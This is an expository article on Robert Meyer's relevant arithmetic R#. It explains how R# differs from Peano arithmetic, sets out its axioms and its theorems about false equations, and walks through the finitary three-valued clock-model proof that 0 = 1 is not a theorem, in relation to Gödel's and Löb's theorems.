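# Relevant arithmetic R# and finitary proofs of its absolute consistency

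## Arithmetic, explosion and Gödel's limit on self-proof

Relevant arithmetic is formal number theory based on a relevant logic, in which "if A then B" holds only when A has some bearing on B. Its best-studied system is R# (read "R sharp"), which the logician Robert K. Meyer proposed in the 1970s. R# combines the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, with the relevant logic R instead of classical logic. Meyer's two founding monographs of 1976 had a very small circulation before they appeared in print in 2021 (Ferguson and Priest 2021, *Meyer's Relevant Arithmetic*).

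Much of the interest in R# comes from a short calculation showing that it cannot prove 0 = 1. Meyer gave every sentence of arithmetic one of three truth values, checked that each theorem of R# takes one of two acceptable values, and found that 0 = 1 takes the third. Meyer (1996) writes in *Kurt Gödel and the Consistency of R##* that the argument needs "little more than truth-tables".

The result seems to contradict Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. According to the theorem, no consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency, which is usually expressed as the statement that 0 = 1 has no proof. In *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2021), Meyer claims that the calculation "repeals" the theorem, a position Ferguson and Priest call risky. The position is milder than it sounds, because Meyer accepts Gödel's mathematics and offers what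 he calls a philosophical correction about which system needs a consistency proof and what "consistent" should mean.

### Peano arithmetic and its proofs

The language of Peano arithmetic (PA) has the constant 0, a successor sign ′ for "the next number", addition, multiplication, equality, and the usual logical words, including "for all numbers x". The numeral 3 is short for 0′′′. A few axioms fix how successor, addition and multiplication behave. PA also has a principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

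A formal proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A machine can therefore check the list line by line without understanding the formulas. This mechanical character allowed Gödel to turn proofs into numbers. If the symbols 0, ′ and = are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the formula 0 = 0′, the official spelling of 0 = 1, becomes the series 1, 3, 1, 2. Using these as exponents of successive primes gives one number, 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ × 7² = 13,230, and factoring that number gives the formula back. The same method turns a list of formulas into a single number. Other coding schemes would work equally well, provided a machine can carry them out.

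Whether the number n codes a proof of the sentence with code m is now a computable question about two numbers. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a set of course notes, explains that PA therefore has a formula for this relation. For any particular n and m, PA proves the formula when the relation holds and its negation when the relation fails. From this formula we obtain □A, the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of A".

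If A has a proof, then some number codes it, and PA can verify this and prove □A. If A has no proof, PA can rule out each candidate number, but that does not amount to a proof that no number codes a proof of A. The sentence ¬□A ("A is not provable") may therefore be true while PA fails to prove it. Meyer emphasizes this point and concludes that negation never works inside a formal arithmetic quite as "not" works in English. A more orthodox reader would describe the same fact as incompleteness, without revising the meaning of "not".

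### What Hilbert asked for

The search for consistency proofs goes back to the German mathematician David Hilbert. In the early 1920s, L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl were attacking classical mathematics for treating infinite totalities as if they were given. Hilbert wanted to keep the infinite and justify its use. He proposed to write mathematics down as a formal system, then prove, by methods that avoid the infinite, that no derivation in the system ends in a contradiction (Zach 2026, *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*).

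Hilbert called the permitted means "finitary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* describes them through their simplest objects, rows of strokes such as 11 and 111. To see that 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, one places 11 before 111, then 111 before 11, and compares the results. General claims are allowed if we read them as claims about any particular case that someone may produce. Consistency is a claim of this kind, namely that no given list of formulas is a derivation of a contradiction. Hilbert never drew an exact boundary around the finitary, and philosophers still disagree about it. William Tait identifies it with primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory that defines functions by simple step-by-step recursion and restricts induction to formulas without quantifiers. Charles Parsons would admit less, and Georg Kreisel would admit as much as PA proves. None of these proposals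 goes beyond PA.

Zach explains how Hilbert reduced the task of ruling out every contradiction in a system to showing that a single formula, ¬0 = 0, has no derivation. An inconsistent classical system proves every formula, including this one, so if ¬0 = 0 has no derivation, the system is consistent. The equation 0 = 1 works just as well and became the customary choice. The puzzle about R# arises because this reduction depends on classical logic.

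### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as now usually stated, holds that any consistent formal system with a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has a sentence in its language that it neither proves nor refutes. The core of the argument uses a sentence G that the system proves equivalent to ¬□G. If the system proved G, some number would code that proof, so the system would prove □G. It would also prove ¬□G, which is equivalent to G. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, and G is true because it amounts to the claim that G has no proof. To show that the system does not refute G either, Gödel needed an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for this stronger assumption in 1936, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes.

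The second theorem comes from carrying out this reasoning inside PA. The argument that G has no proof if PA is consistent uses no advanced mathematics, and PA can reproduce it. PA thus proves that if ¬□(0 = 1), then ¬□G. If PA also proved ¬□(0 = 1), it would prove ¬□G and hence G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

Schwarz observes that an inconsistent classical theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would reassure nobody. Gödel's result damages Hilbert's program because, if PA cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker theory can prove it either, and since about 1934 logicians have almost universally accepted that the finitary methods of Hilbert's school can all be carried out in PA. Gerhard Gentzen did prove PA consistent in 1936, but he used induction along an infinite ordering, up to the ordinal ε₀, which PA cannot justify.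 Meyer contrasts this with a proof for R# that anyone "who can count to 3" will recognize as correct.

Despite Gödel's theorem, PA proves the consistency of each of its finite fragments, taken one at a time. Artemov (2025) recalls this 1952 result of Andrzej Mostowski in *Non-Compact Proofs*. Any actual proof uses only finitely many axioms, so the result comes close to what Hilbert wanted, but it still falls short of a PA proof of the single general sentence ¬□(0 = 1).

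In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite of Gödel's sentence. What becomes of a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability? The answer in Löb (1955), *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, is that it is provable, and the reason is a more general fact now known as Löb's theorem: if a system proves □A ⊃ A, then it proves A. The sign ⊃ is the classical "if", which abbreviates "not-A or B". The theorem relies on three properties of □:

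- if the system proves A, it proves □A;
- the system proves □(A ⊃ B) ⊃ (□A ⊃ □B);
- the system proves □A ⊃ □□A.

Suppose the system proves □A ⊃ A, and let S be a sentence that it proves equivalent to □S ⊃ A. The following argument can be carried out inside the system. If S is provable, then □S is provable too, and together they make A provable. A then follows by □A ⊃ A. This proves □S ⊃ A, which is equivalent to S. The system therefore proves S, so it also proves □S, and from □S and □S ⊃ A it proves A. Schwarz compares the argument to Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" appears to prove that Santa Claus exists.

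Reflection is the principle that if A has a proof, then A holds, written □A ⊃ A and stated in a system about its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system proves □A ⊃ A only when it also proves A, even though reflection seems a minimal requirement for a system one relies on. The second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which A is 0 = 1. PA refutes 0 = 1, so □(0 = 1) ⊃ 0 = 1 and ¬□(0 = 1) are equivalent in PA, and a proof of either would yield a proof of 0 = 1.

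### From one contradiction to every sentence

Hilbert's reduction to a single formula used explosion, the classical principle that a contradiction implies every sentence. The American logician C. I. Lewis gave a well-known argument that explosion follows from steps nearly everyone accepts. Let A be any sentence and B any other, for instance "5 + 3 = 9".

1. A (premise)
2. not-A (premise)
3. A or B (from line 1, since a disjunction is true if one side is)
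4. B (from lines 2 and 3 by disjunctive syllogism: one side of the disjunction is false, so the other must be true) **← the step that relevant logicians reject**

The objection to line 4 depends on why we normally trust disjunctive syllogism. If we are told that the keys are in the drawer or in the car, and that they are not in the drawer, we look in the car because "not in the drawer" rules out "in the drawer". In Lewis's argument, not-A does not rule out A, because A is also a premise. Line 3 is true only because A is, and B was added arbitrarily, so the premises give no reason to accept B.

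An obvious objection is that rejecting disjunctive syllogism discards one of the most ordinary inferences. Meyer replies in *Arithmetic Formulated Relevantly* (2021) that relevant logicians never meant to condemn the informal inference, only the classical way of formalizing it. Slaney explains in *A Fresh Look at Relevant Number Theory* (2024) that disjunctive syllogism is not a derivable rule of R, but applying it to theorems of R always yields a theorem. Whether the same holds for R#, where the rule is called γ, is a separate and harder question.

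Classical logicians argue that explosion does no harm because nobody actually reasons from a contradiction to 5 + 3 = 9. Meyer replies that it harms the search for consistency proofs. If PA had a proof of Gödel's sentence G, a few more steps would yield 5 + 3 = 9 and 5 + 3 = 10. Doubt about a remote and peculiar sentence thus becomes doubt about sums that no one had any reason to question. This seems right as a description of PA, but it only describes how far the effects of a contradiction would spread and gives no reason to think that PA contains one.

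Explosion also merges several things that "consistent" could mean. Meyer lists them from the weakest to the strongest:

| Sense of consistency | What the system must not do |
|---|---|
| Absolute consistency | prove every sentence |
| Safety from 0 = 1 | prove 0 = 1 |
| Numerical | prove any false equation between numbers, such as 2 + 2 = 5 |
| Polynomial | prove any false algebraic identity |
| Safety from 0 ≠ 0 | prove 0 ≠ 0 |
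| Negation consistency | prove both a sentence and its negation |

In PA, a failure of the last sense of consistency is also a failure of the first, so the six senses either all hold or all fail. This need not be so in R#. Meyer's elementary methods establish only the first four senses, since they cannot exclude 0 ≠ 0. This resolves much of the puzzle, because the truth tables show that 0 = 1 is not a theorem of R# without showing that R# is free of contradiction. In *Inconsistent Models for Relevant Arithmetics*, Meyer and Mortensen (1984) describe the result more soberly than the talk of repeal, as one that escapes "incautious formulations" of Gödel's theorem.

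### Two kinds of "if"

A logic that rejects explosion also needs a second conditional. The material conditional A ⊃ B means "not-A or B", so it is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. Inferring B from A and A ⊃ B is then disjunctive syllogism again. For inference, R therefore uses a separate connective, the relevant implication A → B, which does not hold merely because A is false or B is true.

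Meyer's favorite illustration is a pair of sentences:

- 0 = 2 ⊃ 0 = 1 is provable in R#. Zero is not the successor of any number, so 0 ≠ 2 is a theorem, and "0 ≠ 2 or 0 = 1" follows from it.
- 0 = 2 → 0 = 1 is not provable in R#. A proof would need some route from the first equation to the second, and there is none.

Arithmetic modulo 2 shows why supposing that 0 = 2 gives no reason to identify 0 with 1. It works like a clock with two hours, 0 and 1, on which counting one step past 1 returns to 0. On this clock 0 and 2 are the same hour, while 0 and 1 remain different, and addition and multiplication still follow their usual laws. Other equations do follow from 0 = 2. For example, adding 2 to both sides gives 2 = 4, so 0 = 2 → 0 = 4 is a theorem. Slaney states the general rule that R# proves a = b → c = d exactly when the difference between a and b divides the difference between c and d.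 R# therefore does not prove Meyer's second sentence, 0 = 2 → 0 = 1, because 2 does not divide 1. But 0 = 1 implies every equation, since 1 divides everything.

Meyer uses the material conditional to record facts and the relevant conditional for arguments, since good arguments "rest on connections, not facts". Ferguson and Priest regard this as the more cautious case for R#, because one can accept it without disputing PA, noting only that PA has no symbol for the distinction. A classical logician can partly recover the distinction by deleting PA's axiom that zero is not a successor. The two-hour clock satisfies the remaining axioms, so 0 = 1 no longer follows from 0 = 2, even in classical logic. R# differs in blocking the inference while keeping the axiom.

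It is unclear how much of ordinary number theory survives without disjunctive syllogism, and whether any lost results can be recovered without invalidating the three-valued proof. It is also unclear to what extent R# can prove that 0 = 1 is not one of its theorems, and whether that would help an agent that has to trust its own proofs, since Löb's theorem rules out reflection for such an agent in PA. If classical reasoning creates that obstacle, giving it up might be worth the loss.

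## The system R#: its axioms and what it proves

Meyer compares R# with the version of PA in Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* (1952) and finds that the main thing missing from R# is the classical logical axiom A → (B → A). Adding that axiom to R# gives PA.

Slaney dates the proposal of R# to 1974. The first printed account was Meyer's short abstract, *Relevant Arithmetic* (1976), which listed the axioms, sketched the proof that 0 = 1 is not a theorem, and announced a longer work "in preparation". The *Australasian Journal of Logic* first published the two monographs, *Arithmetic Formulated Relevantly* and *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, in 2021, twelve years after Meyer's death.

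### The logics R and RQ

The basic signs of R are ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and →. The sign ∨ ("or") is an abbreviation, with A ∨ B standing for ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B). Slaney gives these axioms, in which A, B and C may be any sentences:

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| A → A | Every sentence implies itself. |
| A → ((A → B) → B) | If A holds, then so does whatever A implies. |
| (A → B) → ((C → A) → (C → B)) | Implications link up into chains. |
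| (A → (A → B)) → (A → B) | A premise that we use twice need appear only once (contraction). |
| (A → ¬B) → (B → ¬A) | An implication still holds if we negate both sides and swap them. |
| ¬¬A → A | Two negations cancel. |
| (A ∧ B) → A and (A ∧ B) → B | A conjunction implies each of its parts. |
| ((A → B) ∧ (A → C)) → (A → (B ∧ C)) | A sentence that implies B and implies C also implies "B and C". |
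| (A ∧ (B ∨ C)) → ((A ∧ B) ∨ C) | "And" distributes over "or". |

R also has two rules. From A and A → B we may infer B, and from A and B we may infer A ∧ B. Classical logic can replace the second rule with the axiom A → (B → (A ∧ B)). In R, A ∧ B implies A, so this axiom would yield A → (B → A), which R rejects.

Like classical logic, R proves every truth-table tautology in "not", "and" and "or", including "A or not-A". R differs here from intuitionistic logic, the logic of constructive proof, which does not prove "A or not-A" but does prove A → (B → A).

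RQ extends R with the quantifier ∀ ("for all"), while ∃ ("for some") abbreviates ¬∀¬. Its additional axioms are mostly ordinary principles for applying general statements and for moving ∀ past the other signs:

- ∀xA(x) → A(t), for any term t
- ∀x(A → B) → (∀xA → ∀xB)
- (∀xA ∧ ∀xB) → ∀x(A ∧ B)
- ∀x(A ∨ B) → (A ∨ ∀xB), if A does not depend on x
- A → ∀xA, if A does not depend on x
- ∀xA, whenever A is itself an axiom

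### The missing axiom

The principle A → (B → A) amounts to the claim that anything at all implies a true sentence. Mathematicians may find it odd but harmless. Its effect on R is drastic, as a short derivation shows:

1. ¬A → (¬B → ¬A) (an instance of the new axiom)
2. ¬A → (A → B) (from line 1, swapping the sides of the inner implication and cancelling negations)
3. B → (A → B) (another instance of the new axiom)
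4. (¬A ∨ B) → (A → B) (from lines 2 and 3)

The left side of line 4 is the material conditional A ⊃ B. R already proves the converse, that A → B implies A ⊃ B, so adding line 4 as an axiom makes the two conditionals equivalent and the logic classical. Meyer therefore obtains PA from R# by adding this one axiom.

If we replace every → in the axioms of R# with ⊃, we get theorems of PA, and the rules remain sound. Every proof in R# therefore becomes a proof in PA, and in this sense R# is a subsystem of PA. So R# is free of contradiction if PA is. Whether R# proves every theorem of PA that contains no → is a much harder question.

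### Arithmetic and induction

The arithmetical axioms would look familiar to any reader of a logic textbook:

- x = x
- x = y → (x = z → y = z)
- x = y → x′ = y′
- x′ = y′ → x = y
- 0 ≠ x′
- x + 0 = x
- x + y′ = (x + y)′
- x × 0 = 0
- x × y′ = (x × y) + x

The last four axioms are rules for calculating. To find 2 + 1, for instance, we write 1 as 0′ and get 2 + 0′ = (2 + 0)′ = 2′ = 3.

Meyer prefers to state induction as a rule: from A(0) and A(x) → A(x′), infer A(x). We can use it to prove 0 + x = x, which is not among the axioms. The case 0 + 0 = 0 is an instance of x + 0 = x. If 0 + x = x, then taking successors gives (0 + x)′ = x′, and the left side equals 0 + x′. This proves 0 + x = x → 0 + x′ = x′, so 0 + x = x follows by the rule.

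The same principle also has an axiom form, (A(0) ∧ ∀x(A(x) → A(x′))) → ∀xA(x), and R# has the same theorems with either form. Classical logicians often write induction in a third form, ∀x(A(x) → A(x′)) → (A(0) → ∀xA(x)). Meyer does not accept this version, which resembles the inference from "B implies C" to "B implies both B and C", where the premise contributes nothing to showing that B implies itself. Formulas that are equivalent in PA need not be equivalent in R#, so anyone who formalizes a proof in R# has to choose between them.

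A more serious restriction is that the induction step must be a relevant implication, A(x) → A(x′), and a proof of A(x) ⊃ A(x′) is not enough. This could have severely weakened the system, since mathematicians routinely use background facts in the middle of an induction. Meyer's solution is to prove (0 = 0 ∧ A(x)) → A(x′) instead. The step can then use any theorem of R#, because 0 = 0 implies them all. R# proves 0 = 0 → (A → A) for every sentence A. Swapping the two antecedents gives A → (0 = 0 → A), so if A is a theorem, 0 = 0 → A is one too.

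With these tools R# proves every true equation between numerical terms and every correct algebraic identity, such as x × (y + z) = (x × y) + (x × z). It also refutes every false numerical equation. For example, we can rewrite 2 + 2 = 7 as 4 + 0 = 4 + 3 and subtract 4 from both sides to get 0 = 3. The axioms deny 0 = 3, because 3 is a successor. Since 2 + 2 = 7 implies 0 = 3, R# proves 2 + 2 ≠ 7. R# can therefore prove or refute every sentence that we build from numerical equations with "not", "and" and "or".

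Meyer could take many of the longer proofs from Kleene almost unchanged. He had to repair others because Kleene quite often infers an arbitrary formula from a contradiction. This weakens the classical defence that nobody reasons by explosion, although the repairs suggest that elementary arithmetic does not need explosion.

### What follows from a false equation

R# differs most visibly from PA in what it derives from false assumptions. In PA, 0 = 2 implies everything. In R#, each consequence needs its own derivation, and the route from 0 = 2 to 0 = 4 shows what such a derivation involves:

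1. 0 = 2 → 2 = 4 (taking successors twice)
2. 0 = 2 → 2 = 0 (reversing an equation)
3. 2 = 0 → (2 = 4 → 0 = 4) (an instance of x = y → (x = z → y = z))
4. 0 = 2 → (2 = 4 → 0 = 4) (chaining lines 2 and 3)
5. 0 = 2 → (0 = 2 → 0 = 4) (from lines 1 and 4, since 0 = 2 implies 2 = 4)
6. 0 = 2 → 0 = 4 (contraction)

We use the assumption 0 = 2 twice, to derive 2 = 4 and to replace the 2 in that equation by 0. Both uses appear in line 5, and contraction merges them.

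Meyer's argument from 3 = 5 to 7 = 7 is more surprising, because its conclusion was never in doubt. Assume 3 = 5. Reversing the equation gives 5 = 3, and combining the two equations gives 5 = 5. Adding 2 to both sides gives 7 = 7. A schoolchild would accept each step, and the argument again uses its assumption twice. Subtracting instead of adding gives equations between smaller numbers, such as 1 = 1. R# therefore proves m = n → k = k for any numbers m, n and k.

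Both examples are instances of Slaney's divisibility law, which in symbols reads, for any numerals a, b, c and d:

**a = b → c = d is a theorem of R# if and only if |a − b| divides |c − d|.**

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, whichever number is larger. Every number divides 0, because any number times 0 is 0, while 0 divides only itself. Four cases show how the law works:

| Implication | Differences | Theorem of R#? |
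|---|---|---|
| 5 = 8 → 1 = 13 | 3 and 12 | Yes, since 3 × 4 = 12 |
| 0 = 4 → 0 = 2 | 4 and 2 | No, since 4 does not divide 2 |
| 4 = 6 → 2 = 3 | 2 and 1 | No, since 2 does not divide 1 |
| 3 = 5 → 7 = 7 | 2 and 0 | Yes, since 2 × 0 = 0 |

R# does not prove 4 = 6 → 2 = 3, which makes the system hard to extend to fractions, because 4/6 and 2/3 are the same fraction.

We can derive the positive half of the law by adding the same number to both sides of an equation, subtracting the same number from both sides, and multiplying both sides by the same number. Induction justifies each operation in R#. For multiplication, suppose that x = y and, as the induction hypothesis, that x × z = y × z. Adding x on the left and the equal number y on the right gives (x × z) + x = (y × z) + y, which is x × z′ = y × z′.

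Now let k be the difference between a and b, and suppose that the difference between c and d is k × m. Since we can reverse any equation, we may assume that a = b + k and c = d + (k × m). Then:

1. a = b → k = 0 (subtracting b)
2. k = 0 → k × m = 0 (multiplying by m)
3. k × m = 0 → c = d (adding d)

Chaining these lines gives a = b → c = d. For example, to prove 5 = 8 → 1 = 13, we go from 5 = 8 to 0 = 3, then to 0 = 12, then to 1 = 13. The negative half of the law needs a different method, because failing to find a derivation does not prove that none exists. That method uses models in which the numbers cycle, like the hours on a clock.

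This pattern requires contraction. Slaney, working with Meyer and Greg Restall, found that without it a = b implies c = d only when the difference between a and b equals the difference between c and d. The derivation from 0 = 2 to 0 = 4 then fails at line 5, and a false equation never implies a true one, so 3 = 5 → 7 = 7 is no longer a theorem. Contraction thus gives R# much of its arithmetical strength as well as its oddest theorems.

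### Facts and laws

Meyer's contrast between 0 = 2 ⊃ 0 = 1 and 0 = 2 → 0 = 1 generalizes. R# proves x′ = 0 ⊃ 1 = 0 directly from the axiom 0 ≠ x′, but it does not prove x′ = 0 → 1 = 0, which would give 2 = 0 → 1 = 0 when x is 1.

Meyer calls the material version an arithmetical fact but not an arithmetical law. Facts describe the numbers once we have them, while laws belong to the principles by which we build the numbers up from 0, and a law must give a way to get from its antecedent to its consequent.

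PA does not distinguish false sentences from absurd ones, so its axiom 0 ≠ x′ is stronger than it looks. In classical logic, a proof that 4 ≠ 0 is also a proof that 4 = 0 is absurd, meaning that it implies every sentence. In R#, 4 = 0 is false but not absurd. Meyer argues that only a theory on which all falsehoods are absurd could give general grounds for the PA reading of this axiom.

Meyer rejects an arithmetical argument for inferring 1 = 0 from 4 = 0 without explosion. If 4 = 0, then 4 × 1 = 4 × 0, and cancelling the 4, as mathematicians routinely do with positive factors, gives 1 = 0. Meyer replies that cancellation is a fact about the numbers and not a law. In the order of construction, 4 × 1 equals 4 × 0 because 1 equals 0, and we cannot in general reason from the equality of the products back to the equality of the factors.

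The reply is not fully convincing, because the successor axiom of R#, x′ = y′ → x = y, does go backwards, from an equation between later numbers to one between earlier numbers. Meyer admits that it seems "a little silly" to prove 2 + 1 = 3 by first proving 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and then subtracting, but the axiom is there for the sake of strength and tradition. The order of construction therefore cannot by itself explain why R# permits subtraction but not cancellation. Arithmetic on a four-hour clock gives a better explanation, since 4 and 0 are the same hour there and subtraction still works, but 1 and 0 remain different. Meyer himself describes the distinction between laws and facts as "at best heuristic".

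### Are these implications relevant?

Theorems such as m = n → k = k are awkward for a relevant arithmetic. In the propositional logic R, A → B is a theorem only if A and B share a propositional letter. Yet R# proves m = n → k = k even when k is unrelated to m and n, which resembles the classical principle that anything implies a truth.

Meyer replies that the natural numbers are so tightly connected that an equation between any two of them bears on all the others. The argument from 3 = 5 to 7 = 7 is meant to show this connection. Meyer is somewhat hesitant, admitting to "a strong pull in each direction" and suggesting that someone might try weakening the subtraction principles to remove these theorems. Meyer also does not regard R as an analysis of relevance, and values it for blocking inferences such as explosion.

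Simple arithmetic gives another reason to accept the disputed theorems. If we multiply both sides of 3 = 5 by 0 and then add 7, we get 7 = 7. Anyone who allows multiplication and addition under an assumption will find it hard to reject this result without making an exception for zero.

Brady (2021), in *The Formalization of Arithmetic in a Logic of Meaning Containment*, does not allow these operations under an assumption. Brady calls m = n → k = k "clearly irrelevant" and traces the trouble to axioms such as m = n → m′ = n′. On Brady's view, A → B should hold only when the meaning of A contains the meaning of B. The equations m = n and m′ = n′ concern different pairs of numbers, and to infer the second from the first we need the additional truth that each number has a unique successor. Brady therefore replaces the axiom with a rule that lets us infer m′ = n′ once we have proved m = n.

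A rule applies only to what we have already proved, whereas an implication can start from something false. A consistent arithmetic doesn't prove 3 = 5, so Brady's rule blocks Meyer's argument from 3 = 5 to 7 = 7. The derivation of 0 = 4 from 0 = 2 fails for the same reason. Brady's proposal avoids the irrelevant conclusions by giving up much of the reasoning about false equations that Meyer wanted → to express. Brady's objection is strong if → has to mean containment of meaning, but Meyer reads → as "implies" and expects arithmetic, as well as logic, to determine what implies what.

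## The finitary proof that 0 = 1 is not a theorem

Meyer proved that 0 = 1 is not a theorem of R# by finding a property that every theorem has and 0 = 1 lacks. Every axiom has the property, and the rules pass it on from premises to conclusions. The calculation needs only the numbers 0 and 1, but whether it proves R# consistent depends on what "consistent" means.

### Seven senses of consistency

Meyer's six senses of consistency range from requiring that some sentence is not a theorem to requiring that no sentence and its negation are both theorems. In *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, Meyer adds a seventh, that everything the system proves is true.

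Each sense includes the weaker ones. A system that proves every sentence proves 0 = 1, which is a false numerical equation, and a false numerical equation is a false identity that happens to have no variables. A false identity in turn has a false numerical instance, such as 4 = 3, which R# refutes. If R# proved a false identity, it would therefore prove a contradiction, and in R# any contradiction implies 0 ≠ 0:

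1. 0 = 0 → (A → A) (a theorem of R#)
2. ¬(A → A) → 0 ≠ 0 (from line 1, negating both sides and swapping them)
3. (A → A) → (¬A ∨ A) (a relevant implication implies the material one)
4. (A ∧ ¬A) → ¬(A → A) (from line 3, negating and swapping again)
5. (A ∧ ¬A) → 0 ≠ 0 (chaining lines 4 and 2)

R# proves 0 = 0, so a proof of 0 ≠ 0 would give a contradiction. For R#, excluding 0 ≠ 0 is therefore the same task as excluding every contradiction. Requiring every theorem to be true also excludes contradictions, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true.

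In PA, explosion makes the first six senses of consistency equivalent to each other, but not to the seventh. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Gödel's sentence G, so we can add ¬G as an axiom without creating a contradiction. The enlarged system is consistent in the first six senses but proves ¬G, which is false. Meyer sets the seventh sense aside because no mechanical test decides which sentences of arithmetic are true.

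In R#, a contradiction implies 0 ≠ 0, but 0 ≠ 0 is not guaranteed to imply 0 = 1, so one can prove that 0 = 1 is not a theorem without first ruling out contradictions.

### A model with two numbers and three values

Meyer's model contains only the numbers 0 and 1, with arithmetic modulo 2, so 1′ = 0 and 1 + 1 = 0. Every even numeral names 0 and every odd numeral names 1.

Each sentence has one of the values +1, 0 and −1. The values +1 and 0 are *designated*, which means that they count as "at least true". Meyer and Mortensen (2021), in *Alien Intruders in Relevant Arithmetic*, write T, N and F for the three values, with N for "neuter". Slaney (2022), in *Models of Relevant Arithmetic*, describes the middle value as "true and false, or confused". The proof does not depend on either reading, since it uses the values only for calculation:

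- An equation has the value 0 if its two sides name the same number on the clock, and −1 if they do not.
- ¬A has the value of A with the sign reversed, so ¬A has the value 0 when A does.
- A ∧ B has the lower of the values of A and B, and A ∨ B has the higher.
- ∀xA(x) has the lower of the values of A(0) and A(1), and ∃xA(x) has the higher.
- A → B has the value in this table:

| | B is +1 | B is 0 | B is −1 |
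|---|---|---|---|
| **A is +1** | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| **A is 0** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **A is −1** | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A true equation gets the middle value 0 instead of +1 because of the axiom 0 ≠ x′. On the clock 0 = 1′ is true, so with only two truth values 0 ≠ 1′ would be false and the axiom would fail. If 0 = 1′ has the value 0, its negation has the value 0 too, and both are designated. The other arithmetical axioms hold on the clock even with only two truth values.

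In the table for →, A → B is designated exactly when the value of B is at least as high as the value of A. The entry for 0 → −1 must be −1, or modus ponens, the rule that infers B from A and A → B, could lead from two designated sentences to an undesignated one. The entry for +1 → 0 must then also be −1, because negating and swapping its sides gives 0 → −1. Meyer and Mortensen note that the rules for "not", "and" and "or" are those of the three-valued logic of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. His table for → differs in three entries, giving 0 → 0 the value +1 and both +1 → 0 and 0 → −1 the value 0.

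The model blocks explosion. The contradiction "0 = 0 and 0 ≠ 0" has the value 0, and 0 = 1 has the value −1, so the implication from the first to the second has the value −1. The classical axiom A → (B → A) fails too. For example, if A is 0 = 0, with the value 0, and B is 0 ≠ 1, with the value +1, then B → A is undesignated, and so is A → (B → A).

### Checking the axioms and rules

A formula with free variables must be designated whichever numbers the variables stand for. The arithmetical axioms require only a few cases:

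- x = x always has the value 0.
- In x = y → (x = z → y = z), suppose first that x and y are different. Then x = y has the value −1 and the whole formula has the value +1. If x and y are the same, x = z and y = z have the same value, so the implication between them is designated. Putting a sentence of value 0 in front of it leaves its value unchanged.
- Taking successors swaps 0 and 1, so x and y are the same exactly when x′ and y′ are. The equations x = y and x′ = y′ therefore always have the same value, and each implies the other.
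- The four axioms for addition and multiplication are correct on the clock and have the value 0. For example, if x and y are both 1, then x + y′ is 1 + 0 and (x + y)′ is 0′, and both are 1.

The remaining axiom, 0 ≠ x′, has two cases:

| x | x′ | Value of 0 = x′ | Value of 0 ≠ x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both values in the last column are designated. The general statement ∀x(0 ≠ x′) has the lower of them, which is 0.

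When checking the axioms of R, we can ignore cases where the left side of the main implication has the value −1, since the whole implication then has the value +1.

| Axiom of R | Why it is designated |
|---|---|
| A → A | Both sides have the same value. |
| A → ((A → B) → B) | If A is 0, then A → B has the same value as B, so the right side is designated. If A is +1, then either B is +1 or A → B is −1, and the right side is +1. |
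| (A → B) → ((C → A) → (C → B)) | If A → B is 0, then A and B are both 0, so C → A and C → B have the same value. If A → B is +1, then A is −1 or B is +1, and either makes the right side +1. |
| (A → (A → B)) → (A → B) | Both sides have the same value. |
| (A → ¬B) → (B → ¬A) | Both sides have the same value. |
| ¬¬A → A | Both sides have the same value. |
| (A ∧ B) → A and (A ∧ B) → B | The lower of two values is never above either of them. |
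| ((A → B) ∧ (A → C)) → (A → (B ∧ C)) | Both sides have the value that → gives for A and the lower of B and C. |
| (A ∧ (B ∨ C)) → ((A ∧ B) ∨ C) | If B is higher than C, the left side has the value of A ∧ B. Otherwise it is no higher than C. |

The quantifier axioms take little extra work to check, because ∀xA(x) has the same value as the conjunction A(0) ∧ A(1). For instance, ∀xA(x) → A(t) is designated because the term t denotes 0 or 1, and a conjunction implies each of its parts. The axiom that moves ∀ past "or" becomes a case of distributing "and" over "or".

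Modus ponens preserves designation. If A → B is designated, the value of B is at least as high as that of A, so if A is designated, B is too. The rule that infers A ∧ B from A and B also preserves designation, since A ∧ B takes the lower of the two values.

For induction, suppose that A(0) is designated and that A(x) → A(x′) is designated for both choices of x. When x is 0, this means that the value of A(1) is at least as high as that of A(0), so A(1) is designated too. The only numbers to check are 0 and 1, so A(x) is designated for every x.

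Every theorem of R# therefore has the value +1 or 0. The equation 0 = 1 has the value −1, so it is not a theorem.

### Clocks with more hours

The two-hour clock does not rule out proofs of all false equations. For example, 2 + 2 = 6 has the value 0 in this model, because 4 and 6 are both even, so the model does not exclude a proof of it. On a three-hour clock, 4 falls on hour 1 and 6 falls on hour 0, so the equation has the value −1 and cannot be a theorem.

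Meyer and Mortensen (1984) define such a model for every modulus (the number of hours on the clock). The rules for the connectives stay the same, and ∀xA(x) has the lowest value that A takes at any hour. The axiom 0 ≠ x′ has the value 0 at the last hour and +1 at the others. For induction, the premise A(x) → A(x′) means that the value of A never falls from one hour to the next. Since the hours form a circle, A has the same value at every hour, and that value is designated because the value of A(0) is.

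A clock with d + 1 hours excludes any false equation m = n whose sides differ by d, because d + 1 does not divide d. A smaller clock is often enough. Slaney gives the example of 12 + 7, which equals 19. A three-hour clock satisfies 12 + 7 = 1, since 19 and 1 differ by 18, but it excludes 12 + 7 = 26, since 19 and 26 differ by 7.

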